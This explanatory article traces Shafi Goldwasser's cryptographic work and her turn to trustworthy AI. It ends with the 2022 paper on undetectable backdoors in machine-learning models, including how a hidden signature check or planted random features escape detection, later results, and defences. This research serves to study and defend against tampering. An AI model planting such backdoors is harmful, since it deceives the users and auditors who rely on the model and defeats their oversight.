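# Shafi Goldwasser's turn from cryptography to trustworthy AI

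## Who is Shafi Goldwasser, and how does a cryptographer reason about trust?

Shafi Goldwasser (born 1959) is an Israeli-American computer scientist and one of the founders of modern cryptography, the mathematics of protecting information from people who try to read or forge it. She shared the 2012 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Silvio Micali. More recently she has applied the methods of cryptography to machine learning. She co-wrote a 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors in machine-learning models, and in August 2026 she co-founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Both draw on a way of reasoning that dates from the early 1980s.

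Goldwasser grew up in Tel Aviv, studied mathematics at Carnegie Mellon and earned her doctorate at Berkeley under Manuel Blum. She joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1983 and also became a professor at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel in 1993, according to the Simons Foundation's *Shafi Goldwasser Appointed Director of the Simons Institute*. From January 2018 to August 2024 she directed the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing at Berkeley, which brings theoretical computer scientists together for semester-long programmes. She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells software for computing on encrypted data.

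### Provable security

Goldwasser and Micali were graduate students when they asked what it means to break a cipher. The cryptographer Mihir Bellare remarked in *Proofs Probable*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that people had used ciphers for some 2,000 years without seriously asking that question. Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, said in the same article that most earlier work was heuristic and had no precise definition of security. He added that part of the difficulty is that security is a negative property, meaning that one has to show that somebody else cannot do something.

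Testing is a poor guide to whether a cipher is secure, because one that someone has secretly broken looks the same from outside as one that nobody has. In many applied fields, practitioners can defend a method that lacks a theorem by pointing out that it works. Goldwasser argued in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, a 2002 survey, that cryptographers cannot, because the only thing a security system produces is the guarantee that nobody will crack it.

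She and Micali answered with provable security, which has three steps. First, the cryptographer defines what the adversary can see and do and what counts as a break. The adversary can be any efficient procedure, so nobody has to guess an attacker's tactics in advance. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. Second, the cryptographer assumes that some mathematical problem is infeasible, such as finding the two large primes behind a given product. The last step is a proof, called a reduction, that shows how to turn any successful attack on the system into an efficient solution of that problem.

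The middle step is an assumption because nobody knew how to do without one. For most of these tasks, a proof of security with no assumption would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. In 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman announced a revolution in cryptography, hopes were high that such a proof was close. None arrived, so cryptographers settled for finding the weakest assumption that would support each task.

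A reduction has value even if the assumption turns out to be false. Either the system is secure or the attack on it solves a famous problem, which mathematicians would welcome. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) teach this as the "win win paradigm" in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, an MIT course. They also teach a negative form of the recipe, in which the proof shows that no solution can exist under the assumption. The cryptographer then has to weaken the definition, weaken the adversary or look for a new kind of assumption.

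Goldwasser acknowledged that the guarantee has limits. It is asymptotic, meaning that it holds for keys that are long enough, and an attack on 512-bit inputs may still be feasible. It also covers only the kind of adversary specified in the definition. A scheme proven secure against someone who only listens may fail against someone who alters messages in transit or persuades the receiver to decrypt a few related ones. Much of the later history of encryption consists of defining stronger adversaries and proving security against them.

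### Why "yes" must not always look the same

Suppose the directors of a company vote on a takeover by each sending the chair one encrypted word, "yes" or "no". They encrypt it with the chair's public key, which anyone can use, but only the chair holds the private key that decrypts it. If encryption is a fixed function, "yes" always produces the same string. An eavesdropper can then learn a vote without decrypting it, by encrypting "yes" herself with the public key and comparing the result with the message she intercepted. This works even if the function is impossible to invert in general, because there are only two messages to try.

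In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) raised two objections to every scheme of this type. First, a function that is hard to invert on a random number might be easy to invert on inputs with structure, such as English sentences. Second, part of a message may be easy to recover even when the whole message is hard to recover. Their test case was poker played over the telephone, where leaking one card's colour or suit spoils the game.

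Their remedy was to toss coins. Each bit gets a great many encodings and the sender picks one at random. The receiver chooses two large primes p and q, keeps them secret, and publishes the product n together with a suitable number Y that is not a square modulo n (that is, no whole number squared leaves remainder Y on division by n). To send the bit b, the sender picks a random r and, in the notation of Sako (2005), in *Goldwasser-Micali Encryption Scheme*, computes

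c = Yᵇ · r² mod n.

A 0 is therefore encrypted as a random square and a 1 as a random non-square. Anyone who knows p and q can quickly tell the two apart. Goldwasser and Micali assumed that nobody else can, which is the scheme's hardness assumption.

In a small example, n = 77 (7 × 11), Y = 76, and 0 stands for "yes". Encrypting "yes" with r = 2, 3 and 10 gives 4, 9 and 23, while encrypting "no" with the same values of r gives 73, 68 and 54. The chair divides the ciphertext by 7 and checks whether the remainder is 1, 2 or 4, the nonzero squares modulo 7, so 23 (remainder 2) is a "yes" and 73 (remainder 3) is a "no". The eavesdropper can encrypt "yes" as often as she likes, but it has fifteen possible ciphertexts, so hers will usually not match the one sent. She could easily factor 77, but when n has several hundred digits, the number of possible ciphertexts is enormous and, under the assumption,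 she has no efficient way to tell the "yes" ciphertexts from the "no" ones.

What exactly has the scheme achieved? Let Xₖ and Yₖ be two random sources of strings, one pair for each key length k. The sources are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient randomised algorithm A and every constant c > 0, once k is large enough,

| Pr[A(t) = 1, t drawn from Xₖ] − Pr[A(t) = 1, t drawn from Yₖ] | < 1/kᶜ.

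A is a test that takes a sample and outputs 0 or 1. The formula requires the difference between its probabilities of outputting 1 on the two sources to be "negligible", meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k. For the fixed encryption of "yes" and "no", the eavesdropper's comparison always outputs 1 on one source and never on the other, so the difference is 1, the largest possible. For the randomised scheme, the difference is negligible if the assumption holds.

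The two sources in the randomised scheme never produce the same number, because the chair could not read the votes if one number could encrypt both "yes" and "no". An observer with unlimited time could therefore always tell the sources apart, and the votes are secret only because this would take too long. The 2022 backdoor paper also relies on a difference that exists but would take too long to detect.

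The proof for longer messages shows how a reduction works. Any k-bit message can be turned into any other by changing one bit at a time, in at most k steps. If a test separates the encryptions of two such messages with a difference of 1/kᶜ, its behaviour must shift by at least 1/kᶜ⁺¹ at some step. Only one encrypted bit changes at that step, so the test has a slight edge in telling a random square from a random non-square. Goldwasser and Micali showed how to amplify such an edge by multiplying the number in question by fresh random squares, which never changes whether it is a square, then running the test on each product and pooling the answers. A slight leak anywhere would therefore amount to a full solution of the underlying problem. They also proved that whatever an adversary can efficiently work out about a message from its ciphertext, it could have worked out without the ciphertext.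 This property, later named semantic security, is closer to what a user wants.

The drawback was that the encrypted message was much longer than the original, since each bit became a number as long as n. Blum and Goldwasser soon found a more efficient version.

### Signatures, proofs and computing on encrypted data

A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone can check. In 1988, Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest published the first signature scheme with a rigorous proof of security, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*. Secure signatures exist exactly when one-way functions do, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert.

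Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff also changed what counts as a proof. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier becomes convinced of a claim by questioning a powerful, untrusted prover. Suppose the prover claims that a number y is not a square modulo n, and the verifier cannot check this alone. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to send a random square or y times a random square, and the prover has to say which it received. If y is not a square, a powerful prover answers correctly every time. If y is a square, the two kinds of question look identical and the prover can only guess. A lying prover therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering twenty questions in a row correctly. The verifier has to accept some small probability of error, and Goldwasser told Communications of the ACM that this imperfection gives such proofs their flexibility.

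Some interactive proofs are also zero-knowledge, meaning the verifier learns only that the claim is true. Election officials could use such a proof to show that they had added up encrypted votes correctly without revealing how anybody voted.

Homomorphic encryption allows computing on data without decrypting it. The 1984 scheme already does this in a limited way. Multiplying the two "no" ciphertexts 73 and 68 modulo 77 gives 36, which is 6² and therefore an encryption of 0. This is the sum of the two encrypted bits, since 1 + 1 = 0 modulo 2, so whoever multiplies the ciphertexts adds the bits without seeing either. Fully homomorphic encryption extends this to any computation, so a hospital could have an outside company analyse its records while the company sees only ciphertext. It takes a lot of computation, and in 2017 Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, judged the schemes of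 the time practical only for simple computations.

### Functions that no efficient learner can learn

Cryptography was connected to machine learning long before either field had much to do with neural networks. *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986), by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, opened with a challenge from Alan Turing. He had put a small program on a Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict a new one. Goldwasser and her colleagues showed how to build programs for which this is provably impossible, provided one-way functions exist.

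A truly random function from k-bit strings to k-bit strings is too big to write down. For k = 40, the table of its values fills about 44 trillion bits. A pseudorandom function has a key of only k bits, and anyone with the key can compute it quickly. Without the key, no one can efficiently distinguish it from a truly random function, even if they can get its values at any inputs they choose.

The construction starts from a generator that stretches a random k-bit string into 2k bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. The secret key is the root of a binary tree with k levels below it. At each node above the leaves, the generator runs on that node's string, and the first half of the output becomes the left child and the second half the right child. To evaluate the function, an algorithm follows the input's bits down from the root, going left for 0 and right for 1, and returns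 the string at the leaf. The tree has 2ᵏ leaves, but each evaluation needs only k runs of the generator.

Goldreich and colleagues then described an exam. A learner queries the function as many times as its running time allows, chooses an input it has not queried, and receives the function's true value there and a random string, in random order. If the function is pseudorandom, no efficient learner can pick out the true value noticeably more than half the time. So the learner cannot even recognise the answer, let alone produce it. Goldreich and colleagues contrasted this with a hopeful view of physics as a prediction problem, in which the laws are simple, the scientist may choose the experiments, and an approximate answer is good enough. The learner fails the exam despite having all of these advantages.

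Bogdanov and Rosen explain the reason. Suppose a learner could predict a pseudorandom function with a yes-or-no output 99 per cent of the time. We could train it on some values of an unknown function and check its prediction at a new input. The prediction would nearly always be right for the pseudorandom function, but right only half the time for a truly random one, because the new value would be unrelated to the old ones. The learner could therefore be used to tell the two apart, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function. A number of examples proportional to the length of the key contains enough information to determine the function, but extracting that information takes too long.

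Changing the type of model doesn't help either. A February 2026 lecture in MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026) stresses that the result doesn't depend on the form of the learner's hypothesis, so a decision tree, a neural network or any other efficient rule will do no better. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant built on pseudorandom functions to show that efficient learners cannot learn whole classes of simple-looking functions.

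This implies less about machine learning in practice than it may seem to, because it concerns functions built to be unlearnable. There is no reason to expect the rule that separates photographs of cats from photographs of dogs to be one of them. The result does rule out general promises about learning, since no efficient method can learn everything that is efficient to compute if cryptography is possible.

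Learning theory also has consequences for cryptography, because every successful learning algorithm is a potential attack on a cipher. Efficient algorithms can learn linear threshold functions, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a cutoff, so no pseudorandom function can take that form. By 1991 the two fields had exchanged enough ideas for Rivest to survey their contributions to each other in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*.

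Learning theory gave cryptography some of its best hard problems, a relationship Goldwasser summarized on a slide in a 2018 lecture as "Bliss for Crypto is a Nightmare for ML". One such problem is learning with errors, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The task is to find a secret list of n numbers from equations that are each slightly wrong. School algebra could find the list from about n exact equations, but the errors make the problem as hard as certain lattice problems, which involve finding short distances in regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe those are infeasible even for quantum computers. Fully homomorphic encryption relies on learning with errors being hard.

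## When did she turn to AI, and what reasons did she give?

By 2014 Goldwasser was using cryptography to let people apply machine learning to private data. In 2018 she told fellow cryptographers that safe machine learning was their field's next frontier, and by December 2020 she had settled on three aims in her lectures: privacy, verification and robustness. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors therefore came out of research she had begun several years earlier.

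### Private data and Duality Technologies

Her earlier work on learning had mostly shown limits on what can be learned, and she continued some of that work. In 2014, she, Aloni Cohen and Vinod Vaikuntanathan extended the 1986 result on pseudorandom functions. Goldwasser later summarized the extension as showing that some functions remain unlearnable even if the learner can ask how many inputs in a given interval get the answer "yes".

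In the same year she was the fourth author of a paper with a different purpose, *Machine Learning Classification over Encrypted Data* (Bost, Popa and colleagues, 2014). In its example, a hospital has a patient's record that it may not reveal, and a company has a trained model that could make the diagnosis but that it doesn't want to give away. The paper's protocols let the hospital get the diagnosis while the record and the model stay hidden.

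A linear classifier, the simplest kind of model, multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a cutoff. Suppose the weights are 3 and 2, the cutoff is 20, and the patient's measurements are 4 and 5. The hospital sends the measurements encrypted, and homomorphic encryption lets the company compute an encryption of 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22 without seeing the 4 or the 5. The company can't let the hospital decrypt the 22, because totals for two different patients would usually be enough to solve for both weights. So the two sides run a further protocol that compares the encrypted total with the cutoff and reveals only which is larger.

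Many classifiers use weighted sums and encrypted comparisons, so Bost and colleagues built a library of these operations. They used it for linear classifiers, decision trees and naive Bayes, a method that combines the probabilities attached to each feature. They presented the work at a network security conference in February 2015.

These protocols run a model that has already been trained. Training a model on encrypted data is much harder, because the computation goes through the whole data set many times and the data often belong to several institutions that are not allowed to show them to each other.

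Goldwasser has had a commercial interest in this technology since the end of 2016, when she co-founded Duality Technologies with Vaikuntanathan and others. She is the company's chief scientist. According to Hackett (*Walmart, Microsoft, AT&T-Backed Foundry Invests Millions in Encryption Pioneer*, 2018), the company was briefly named Genome Safe because its founders first had health records and DNA in mind. They then widened its market to finance and insurance. In November 2018 it announced a $4 million funding round led by Team8, an Israeli venture firm. It also had a grant from the US National Institutes of Health for work on genome analysis.

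When Goldwasser recommends that hospitals compute on encrypted data, she is recommending the kind of product her company, Duality, sells. The organisers of an industry data conference listed Duality among her affiliations for her keynote, *AI and cryptography* (2019). The biographies printed with her academic talks at Columbia, MLSys and NeurIPS in 2019 and 2020 left it out. She mentioned it in her Strachey Lecture (University of Oxford, 2025). Her commercial interest mainly concerns the privacy part of her programme, since Duality's business, as Hackett described it, has little to do with checking models or making them robust.

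Her main example in that lecture was a 2020 genome-wide association study that involved Duality. Such studies search the DNA of many people for variants that go with a disease. They need very large numbers of people, but medical centres can't freely pool their patients' records. In her scheme, each centre encrypts its data and a server runs the analysis on the ciphertexts. The centres hold separate pieces of the decryption key, which they combine only to decrypt the result. The scheme is secure if the learning with errors problem is hard and the key holders don't all collude. The researchers extrapolated from their tests to estimate the running time for 100,000 people and 500,000 variants on a single server.

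Security here means that the encrypted records reveal nothing beyond what the result reveals. Goldwasser pointed out that the result could still expose private data, since a model could in principle contain a list of everybody's data. Preventing this requires a separate technique, differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the output.

Goldwasser said the method works easily for linear regression and can also be used for logistic regression, but not yet for large language models. For large data such as pathology slides, researchers in 2024 combined it with secure hardware, a chip that decrypts data internally and is supposed to leak nothing. She warned that an attacker may be able to learn secrets from such a chip's power consumption or from traces left by an earlier user. But she was impatient with the general complaint that homomorphic encryption is impractical,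 because in her experience impractical techniques usually become practical later.

### The 2018 lecture

In May 2018, Goldwasser gave an interview to Future Hindsight, a podcast on civic life. The podcast's summary describes two of the problems they discussed: algorithms trained on existing social norms can perpetuate unfairness, and people who know which algorithm is in use can tweak the data to get the outcome they want (Future Hindsight, 2018).

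Goldwasser gave her fullest early account of her reasons for turning to AI in a lecture at Crypto 2018, a major annual cryptography conference. She opened by recalling the 1981 conference as exciting, informal and "art rather than a science". She thought machine learning was in a similar state, because people were excited about deep neural networks but had no theory of them. Yet machine learning was already being used to decide who gets a loan, who is a flight risk and which neighbourhoods to police, so she argued that it was too important to be left to practice alone. She also said that power had suddenly shifted to whoever held the data, and that cryptographers had spent more than thirty years on ways to keep computation private and correct.

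She listed eight challenges and said that cryptographers were already working on two of them: keeping data and models private, and proving that nobody had tampered with a model or poisoned its training data. The other six were still open, and included fairness, the kind of randomness that training needs, and redesigning learning algorithms to run more easily under encryption.

One was the problem of adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Researchers had found defences against particular kinds of alteration. Goldwasser's "holy grail" was a model that an attacker could fool only by solving a cryptographically hard problem. Such a model would have the same kind of guarantee as her 1984 encryption scheme.

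Another aim was to trace the unauthorised use of data and models. For models, she described a watermark. The owner trains the network to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs and can later use those inputs to prove ownership. (In the backdoor paper, similar hidden behaviour is the threat.) For data, she conjectured that tracing is possible unless the developer used a privacy-preserving learning algorithm. If she was right, two of her aims conflict. A method that protects the people in a data set would also protect a developer who had taken the data without permission, which she called a double-edged sword.

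She said openly that machine learning would benefit cryptographers by letting them put thirty years of "crypto computing" into practice and giving them new theory to develop.

### How the talks changed

In her March 2019 keynote, Goldwasser took the "next frontier" message to data professionals. That November she lectured at Columbia University. The abstract of *Safe Machine Learning* (2019) states that successes in cryptography had often been bad news for machine learning, and vice versa, but that today "the goals of the two fields are aligned". She later repeated this claim.

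Goldwasser reused most of that abstract in *The Emerging Role of Cryptography in Trustworthy AI* (2020) for MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems. She changed "the safe use of machine learning" to "the trustworthiness of AI and machine learning" and named three problems: keeping training data private, verifying models, and tracing modified models. That December, in *Robustness, Verification, Privacy* (2020) at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, she listed robustness instead of tracing and promised results on adversarial examples "controlled by worst case adversaries". The organisers' summary of her Women in Data Science talk, also titled *The Emerging Role of Cryptography in Trustworthy AI* (2021), made the same substitution.

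Privacy and verification appear throughout the series. Robustness, already on the 2018 list, became the regular third aim at the end of 2020. Tracing and fairness dropped out of the announcements, although she still mentioned fairness at Oxford in 2025 as a property one might want to verify.

After the backdoor paper, her titles became less reassuring. She called her talk at a French computer-security meeting *Constructing and deConstructing Trust in ML* (2023). The abstract listed the usual three aims and, if time allowed, an extra topic, building trust in the legal domain. In 2024 she spoke to the OpenAI Forum, a speaker series run by the company, about backdoors and ways to remove their effect without finding them. According to the Forum's summary of *On Trust* (2024), she argued that audits of finished models often miss tampering, so developers should have to prove that they followed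 the agreed steps during training.

Goldwasser began using the term "AI safety" in her titles in 2025. Her talk at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, in a recording dated 14 April, was still called *Trust and Distrust in ML* (2025), with privacy, verification and robustness in the subtitle. Three days later, at a Berkeley workshop on the safety of superintelligent language models, she spoke on what the theory of cryptography can tell us about AI safety. In October, for a forum at MIT's computer science laboratory, she reused her 2023 abstract almost word for word in *What Cryptography Can Tell Us about AI* (2025), but changed the optional topic at the end from the legal domain to "the limits and possibilities of AI safety". The same phrase introduces three mathematical results in the abstract of *What Can Cryptography Tell Us About AI?*, a seminar by Greg Gluch of the Simons Institute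 that she co-hosted at MIT.

Goldwasser had spoken of "safe" machine learning since 2018. At that time she meant protection against stolen data, rigged models and unfair decisions, while the 2025 workshop was about machines more capable than people.

### What she led at the Simons Institute

Small groups of researchers organise the Simons Institute's programmes, so not everything it did on AI while Goldwasser was director was her work. In summer 2024, for example, it ran a programme on AI, psychology and neuroscience, and she was not among the nine organisers.

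Goldwasser was one of more than twenty speakers at the April 2025 workshop, but she did not organise it either. It took place after her term, as part of a programme on large language models. IVADO, the Montreal consortium that ran it jointly with the institute, names Yoshua Bengio, Siva Reddy, Sasha Rush and Umesh Vazirani as organisers in its announcement, *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* (2025).

Her part in the institute's summer 2025 cryptography programme was much larger. Colwell describes it as her project in *The Silent Guardian*, a profile written for UCNI, which helped fund the programme. According to UCNI, she brought together the five cryptographers who planned it with her, and they assembled more than 50 researchers. One stated goal was to ensure that machine-learning models give correct results even when they run on untrusted computers. The programme was still mainly about cryptography.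 Kannan (2024), the institute's associate director, advertised it as "Cryptography 10 Years Later: Obfuscation, Proof Systems, and Secure Computation". Obfuscation means scrambling a program so that people can run it without learning how it works.

### Her reasons

Goldwasser explained her reasons at greatest length in a lecture at the University of Oxford in March 2025. She said she had given some version of the lecture five or six years earlier, which fits the dates of the Columbia and MLSys talks.

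Goldwasser said that all of cryptography's tools serve one purpose, to let us use technology we don't trust as if we could trust it. Encryption and signatures, for example, let people communicate and bank as though no one were eavesdropping or impersonating customers. She thinks the same approach should apply to AI, because most people who use it depend on models that they didn't train, don't understand and don't control. The approach begins with definitions, and she complained that machine-learning papers have brilliant ideas but very rarely define what they are doing.

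Cryptography needs an adversary, because encryption is pointless if nobody is listening, but machine learning was not invented to defeat one. Goldwasser said this objection used to be machine-learning researchers' gut reaction. She answered that AI systems are now very attractive targets for states as well as commercial rivals. She also argued that researchers should not guess the attacker's strategy, as in cryptography. Some defences of image classifiers assume that an attacker will make only certain changes to a picture, and she saw no reason why someone who can stick a patch on a stop sign should respect that limit.

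She had a different adversary in mind for each aim. For privacy, it is whoever trains the model, because they receive the data. For verification, it is the company that supplies the model, which may have skimped on computing, so the buyer needs a way to check. For robustness, it can be nature, because the data a model is used on drift away from the data it was trained on.

This last case stretches the idea of an adversary, because nature has no intentions. The worst-case approach still covers it, since a guarantee that holds against every efficient adversary also holds against an accident of the same kind. But such guarantees are harder to get and, as Goldwasser acknowledged, sometimes provably impossible. The claim that the two fields' goals are now aligned also needs qualifying. Cryptographers and machine-learning researchers may both want trustworthy models, but cryptography also helps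 people who want to sabotage them, as the backdoor paper showed.

Her worry about power was the same as in 2018. By 2025 she also called machine learning the scientific breakthrough of our times, and said she might not have used that slide when she first gave the talk. She said that trusting models so quickly made her "very nervous", maybe because she was "of a certain age", though she thought it should make everybody nervous in critical applications. At the end she read out a passage about how passive people have been about a risk of human extinction from AI. "I don't know, it sounds good," she said, then added more firmly that safety is important and "we should work on it".

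## What did the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors prove, and how was it received?

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir use an invented case to explain what worries them. A bank with no machine-learning staff hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a program that reads loan applications and answers "approve" or "deny".

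The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but this reveals very little about how it treats rare inputs. Snoogle could have built the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, guarantees approval. Snoogle could then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service. Can the bank detect this before using the classifier?

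Researchers had planted and hunted such backdoors for years, mostly by trial and error. They tended to call a backdoor hidden if it got past existing detectors. Vaikuntanathan told Quanta Magazine that this reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s. He and his co-authors started with a definition, as Goldwasser and Micali had done for encryption.

### The definition

Call the honest training procedure Train. A backdoor is a pair of efficient algorithms. One trains a classifier h and also outputs a secret key. The other takes an input x and the key, and returns a new input x′ with

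‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h(x′) = −h(x),

where 1 stands for "approve", −1 for "deny", and γ limits the size of the change. The backdoor is undetectable if the resulting classifiers are computationally indistinguishable from those that Train produces. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests that only feed in inputs and read outputs. It is white-box undetectable if it holds even for tests that get the full description of the classifier, including every weight.

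A backdoored classifier must therefore be about as accurate as an honest one. Otherwise the bank could expose it simply by measuring accuracy.

### Testing from outside

The first theorem shows that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure for any kind of classifier has a black-box undetectable backdoor. The existence of one-way functions is as mild an assumption as any in cryptography.

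The proof uses digital signatures. The backdoored classifier checks each input for a valid signature from Snoogle. If there isn't one, it gives the same answer as the honest classifier. To detect a difference, the bank would have to submit an input with a valid signature, which means forging one without the key. An efficient test that did this would break the signature scheme and the one-way function it is based on.

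Running more tests doesn't help. If a random input has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of matching a 128-bit secret, a billion random tests have about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of finding a match. Choosing the tests cleverly doesn't help the bank either, because the signatures are secure against every efficient strategy.

If the bank opens the model, it may well see that something is checking signatures, but it can't find any input on which the check makes a difference, because that would again mean forging a signature. Customers can't copy the trick either, because seeing altered applications doesn't help them alter another, just as seeing signed letters doesn't help anyone forge a new one. Goldwasser and her co-authors call such a backdoor non-replicable.

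The bank example fits the theorem only loosely. An input must be longer than the signature it hides, and the change is small only relative to the whole input. A photograph is easily long enough, but a form with a name, age, income and address may not be.

### Reading the weights

Suppose the bank does have experts and lacks only computing power. It tells Snoogle which kind of network to train, on which data and by which method, and then inspects every weight. In this setting, Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for two simple kinds of network.

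One of them uses random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The classifier is

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

Each cosine is a random feature of the application x. The trainer draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random and keeps them fixed, so training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. An honest trainer draws the gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution, which looks like a round, fuzzy cloud in many dimensions. Snoogle draws them from a distribution that looks the same except for stripes visible from only one direction, and that direction is the key. Snoogle otherwise follows the bank's instructions.

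The proof is a reduction. Suppose the bank had an efficient test that could distinguish backdoored networks from honestly trained ones. Anyone could then put numbers of unknown origin in the first layer, train the output weights as usual and run the test to find out whether the numbers contained the hidden stripes. Detecting those stripes is a problem known as continuous learning with errors. Like the original learning with errors, it is as hard as certain lattice problems, so the bank's test could be used to solve those too.

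The changes that set off the backdoor are small. Most non-trivial classifiers in d dimensions have natural adversarial examples at a distance of about √d, while this backdoor needs a change of only about dᵋ, where ε can be any small positive number. With a million coordinates and ε = 0.1, the backdoor needs a change of roughly 4 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

The other network has a single hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The proof relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding a direction, involving only a few coordinates, in which otherwise featureless data vary slightly more than in other directions. This problem is hard if the planted clique conjecture is true, meaning that no efficient algorithm can find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large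 random network. The guarantee is weaker for this network because, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, a tester's advantage in detecting the backdoor tends to zero but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

The white-box backdoors are also not protected against copying. The same change works on every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after Snoogle alters it can find the change and use the backdoor.

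### Certifying robustness

Even if someone invented a training method whose classifiers had no adversarial examples, by the first theorem Snoogle could still produce a classifier in which every input has one. Someone who can only query the finished classifiers has no efficient way to distinguish it from a robust one.

The result applies to any robust training method, including ones not yet invented, but it doesn't rule out every certificate. An inspector who reads the weights faces a proven obstacle only for the two simple networks, and could also check the training instead of the finished classifier.

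That last option is the first of three defences Goldwasser and her co-authors considered. Snoogle would have to prove, by an interactive proof, that it ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data. Because the white-box backdoors enter only through the random numbers, Snoogle would also have to use random numbers supplied by the bank, prove that its own are truly random, or get them from several servers, at least one of them honest. The proof takes Snoogle considerably more work than the training alone. It also works only for a client who knows which algorithm to ask for, so a bank that is paying for Snoogle's expertise would have nothing to check the work against.

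The bank could also train the classifier a little further itself, hoping to damage whatever Snoogle hid. But the paper proves that any network can be rewritten, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function and gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. A bank that inspected the weights would notice that its training had no effect, but the black-box theorem doesn't cover that case. The paper left open whether the white-box backdoors can survive further training.

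The third defence runs the classifier on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than Snoogle's change, the original and the altered application get nearly the same answer. But more noise makes the classifier less accurate, and if Snoogle knows the noise level, it can prepare a backdoor that uses larger changes.

### Reception and the objection about deep networks

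The Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, accepted the paper in 2022. Quanta reported on it the following year and disclosed that the Simons Foundation funded both the magazine and the institute Goldwasser then directed.

The outside experts quoted in Quanta Magazine responded favourably. Ankur Moitra, who works on machine learning at MIT, found the paper "very thought-provoking" and hoped it would lead to results on deeper models. His MIT colleague Aleksander Mądry was not surprised by the result but was glad that somebody had given the field's intuitions a firm basis. Yuval Ishai, a cryptographer at the Technion in Haifa, found it ironic that the dark side of learning is useful for cryptography and vice versa. He expected the work to matter in practice eventually, as most theoretical advances in cryptography do.

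The main objection is that modern networks have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, which might erase any pattern in the initial random numbers. The 2022 paper proves white-box undetectability only for networks with one hidden layer, whose weights stay random. Mądry told Quanta that proofs about many layers are much harder because of the "cascading behavior" between them.

The definition of *undetectable* is also hard to apply to trained deep networks. A backdoored model must be indistinguishable from a clean one, so a proof has to specify what clean models look like. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this is easy for a single random layer, because the weights come from a known distribution. Nobody can write down the corresponding distribution for an ordinary deep network after training. Eggen and colleagues adapted the 2022 approach to modern image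 classifiers and conjecture, but do not prove, that the resulting backdoor is undetectable.

In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues proved a white-box result for a class of neural networks and language models. They used program obfuscation, which is still far too slow for practical use. Their models without a backdoor also have to contain obfuscated circuits, so the backdoored models resemble these artificial models rather than the networks that companies train today.

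*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) came closer. Its theorem covers deep networks whose first layer is random, stays fixed and compresses the input, and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Unlike Snoogle's key, the key here lets the trainer take any input and find a different one that the network maps to almost the same output. Every honest network of this type also contains such pairs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find them efficiently.

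Even unlimited computing power therefore helps a detector little. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the best possible test has an advantage of about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 1 per cent when n is 10,000 times m. This answers the part of the objection about depth but not the part about training, because the first layer stays fixed during training.

Bogdanov and colleagues also reported a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them in the 2022 paper's lattice-based construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but its owner has no real advantage over a skilled outsider. The 2022 paper contained no analysis of how well an outsider could do.

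### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Zamir told Quanta that people can clean their hands without knowing whether they are dirty. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues formalized this idea in theorems in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), which they presented in 2025 at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading theory conference.

The method comes from 1980s work on programs that correct themselves, and it doesn't require finding the inputs that cause errors. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 10 but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute 3 + 5, the method picks a random number, say 4, and uses the program to compute 3 + 4 and 5 − 4. It then uses the program to add the two answers, 7 and 1, which gives 8. Each of the three calls fails at most 15 per cent of the time, so the result is right more than half the time. Repeating the procedure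 with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

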